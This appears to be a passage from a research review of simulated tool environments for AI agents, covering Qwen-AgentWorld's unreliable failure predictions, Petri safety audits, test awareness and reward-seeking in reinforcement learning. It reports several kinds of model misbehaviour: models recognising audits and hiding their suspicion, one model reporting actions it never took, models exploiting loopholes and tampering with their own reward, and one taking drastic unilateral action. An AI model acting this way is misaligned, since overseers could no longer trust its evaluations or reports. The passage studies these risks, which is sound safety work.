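Qwen-AgentWorld's exit-code predictions are least reliable when a script fails, which is when a safety check is most needed. Of the 700 scripts, 612 ended normally, so a model that always predicted success would have been right 87% of the time. Qwen-AgentWorld scored only slightly higher, and CWM scored lower. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 4 of the 13 scripts that ended in an error and about half of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. It also missed most of the failures in *GlobeBench*.

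Both models also underestimated running times in 95% of cases. In one test, Qwen-AgentWorld printed the correct result of a calculation as if it had finished within 30 seconds, but the real program was still running after an hour.

Qwen-AgentWorld did well against hidden instructions. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict what code does can ignore comments, which have no effect when the code runs. But a general-purpose model wrote these attacks without adjusting them to Qwen-AgentWorld's responses, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

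The danger a wrong prediction adds depends on what the agent would have done without it. If the agent would have run the script anyway, the prediction adds none. The risk grows if a developer drops another safeguard, such as human approval, because the simulator seems to do the same job.

### Defences

Imgrund and colleagues advise developers to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted. They propose several protections but don't measure how well any of them works.

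One remedy is to give the simulator more information about the real machine. In one test, both models predicted that a recently added command option would work, but the test machine's older version of the software rejected it. Qwen-AgentWorld's prompt already includes an initial state, where such details can go. The researchers also suggest training simulators on deliberately misleading scripts.

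For random values, the agent can choose the numbers itself and use them in both the simulation and the real run. Where that isn't possible, it can request several predictions and compare them. If a harmful outcome appears in 10% of predictions, ten predictions have a 65% chance of showing it at least once. Comparing predictions works only if the predictions vary as real outcomes do. Qwen-AgentWorld tended to predict that competing processes would finish in the order the script lists them, so it might never show the harmful order.

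Limits on time, memory and tokens are more dependable because they work even when the prediction is wrong. But stopping a program halfway can leave a system in a broken state.

### Safety tests with simulated tools

Safety researchers were using language models to simulate tools before Qwen-AgentWorld. In ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, a language model simulated the tools so that researchers could look for harmful behaviour without putting real accounts or files at risk. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is a widely used successor. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, talks to the model under test and writes the results of that model's tool calls. Another model then judges the transcript. AI companies report findings from Petri in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

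These tests have the same sim-to-real gap that Liu and colleagues define for other scores. For example, an agent might try to send a confidential file to a stranger, only for the simulated email service to return an invented error. The agent may then give up, and the testers would never see what it would have done if the email had gone through.

The model may also detect that it is in a test and behave better than usual. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models output text saying they might be in a test in 17% to 21% of audits. When models compared Petri audits with matching real sessions, they rated the audit less realistic 95% of the time.

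Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the audits more convincing. At each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. They then asked the tested model to compare whole audits with real conversations. The table shows how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

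| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Better simulation helps, but these models could still usually pick out the audit. They mentioned their suspicions much less often, which could give testers false confidence. In a related experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, stated suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%, but the model still identified the real conversation as more realistic in 89% of comparisons. Comparing two conversations directly is easier than noticing a test unprompted, so the true rate of recognition is probably between under 1% and 89%. Some of the gains may also not hold under a different measure, because the same model chose the convincing drafts and rated their realism.

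In coding tests, the researchers also ran the model inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the realism figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but its stated suspicion stayed about the same. The problem also occurs in ordinary coding work. When the auditor re-created 50 ordinary sessions from their opening requests, the best single method scored below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

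More realistic audits also changed the safety results. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were buried in routine work, although it had refused blunter versions. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't carried out. GPT-5.5 behaved less worryingly, mainly because the realistic audits no longer set up the situations in which it had taken drastic action on its own. An unrealistic simulation can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. However, some of the change may have occurred because the revised audits also drifted away from their original scenarios.

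Models recognize tests less often in some other settings. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. They rarely remarked that the surroundings were simulated. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of all episodes, its measured rate of unsafe behavior would be 36% instead of 39%, a fairly small error. But suspicion may not have made it safer, because an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that it was supposed to pour the liquid, and poured it.

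None of these studies used Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator. It might produce more believable tool results than a general-purpose auditor, but that would help only where the tool results reveal the test. It would not fix an implausible task, such as an easy chance to sabotage a competitor. Another option is to start from real data. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, OpenAI researchers had new models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, and found that the models suspected a test about as often as in normal use.

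### Practising dangerous operations

Training an agent in simulation is clearly safer than training it on real systems. The agent can delete a simulated customer database, see what happens and start again without anyone losing data. Qwen wants to simulate irreversible operations like this, as well as private systems that outsiders can't copy. Written instructions can also make rare disasters more frequent in the simulation.

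How often harm occurs in training matters. In the training tasks in *TAP* (2026), carrying out a request immediately was harmless in about 90% of episodes and harmful in the rest. Checking first almost always prevented the harm, but the extra steps reduced the reward when there was no danger. Before training, agents avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of the risky episodes on one set of tasks, and ordinary training with GRPO made them check even less.

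A simple inequality shows why. If checking always prevents the harm, it pays only when

$$p\,h > c$$

where $p$ is the share of risky episodes, $h$ is the reward lost when harm occurs, and $c$ is the reward lost by checking. With $p=0.1$, $h=0.3$ and $c=0.05$, skipping the check costs 0.03 on average and saves 0.05, so training favours the careless agent. If the developer makes 30% of episodes risky, skipping costs 0.09 and training favours the check.

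A simulator that predicts success too often shifts this balance the wrong way, because some dangerous actions will appear harmless. Qwen-AgentWorld has trouble predicting errors, which is a reason for concern, although an error message is not the same as harm. Controlled simulation could correct the balance if developers specified the harmful consequences and penalised agents for causing them. Qwen used its control instructions to make tasks harder and didn't test whether its agents became more careful.

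A habit can spread even if the reward doesn't measure it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small artificial example, where a trait with no effect on the reward became more common because it tended to accompany successful actions. Suppose half of an agent's attempts skip a confirmation step, and 80% of those succeed within the time limit, compared with 60% of the attempts that include the step. Attempts that skip it then make up 57% of the successes, so training that reinforces successes will also reinforce skipping.

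Models can learn worse habits from faulty environments. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built four games with loopholes, including one in which a model could tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A simulator creates the same kind of loophole when it reports a success that should have been a failure.

### Varied tasks and reward-seeking

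A more general concern is that training could change an agent's goals. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it aims at whatever its grader rewards rather than at the task itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

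For example, if a developer divides 400,000 attempts among four environments, an agent has 100,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each. With 4,000 environments, it has only 100. A habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 400,000 attempts either way. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

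Qwen's 4,000 simulated OpenClaw environments provide varied training, so the prediction could apply to them. Nobody has tested it on Qwen-AgentWorld or on agents trained inside it. Qwen generated the environments from a small pool of real sessions, so they may be less varied than one would expect of 4,000 environments.

Doing what the user meant also works in every environment, and it earns as much as reward-seeking as long as the grader is right. The two strategies earn different rewards when the grader counts a failure as a success, as happened increasingly often in Mao and colleagues' simulated shop. Accurate scoring may therefore matter as much as the number of environments.

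Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The prediction is about the number of environments, which neither study varied.

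Outside researchers could run that test with the public 35B simulator. They would train one copy of an agent in a few dozen simulated environments and another in several thousand, keeping the total number of attempts the same. They would then measure which copy sides more with its grader.
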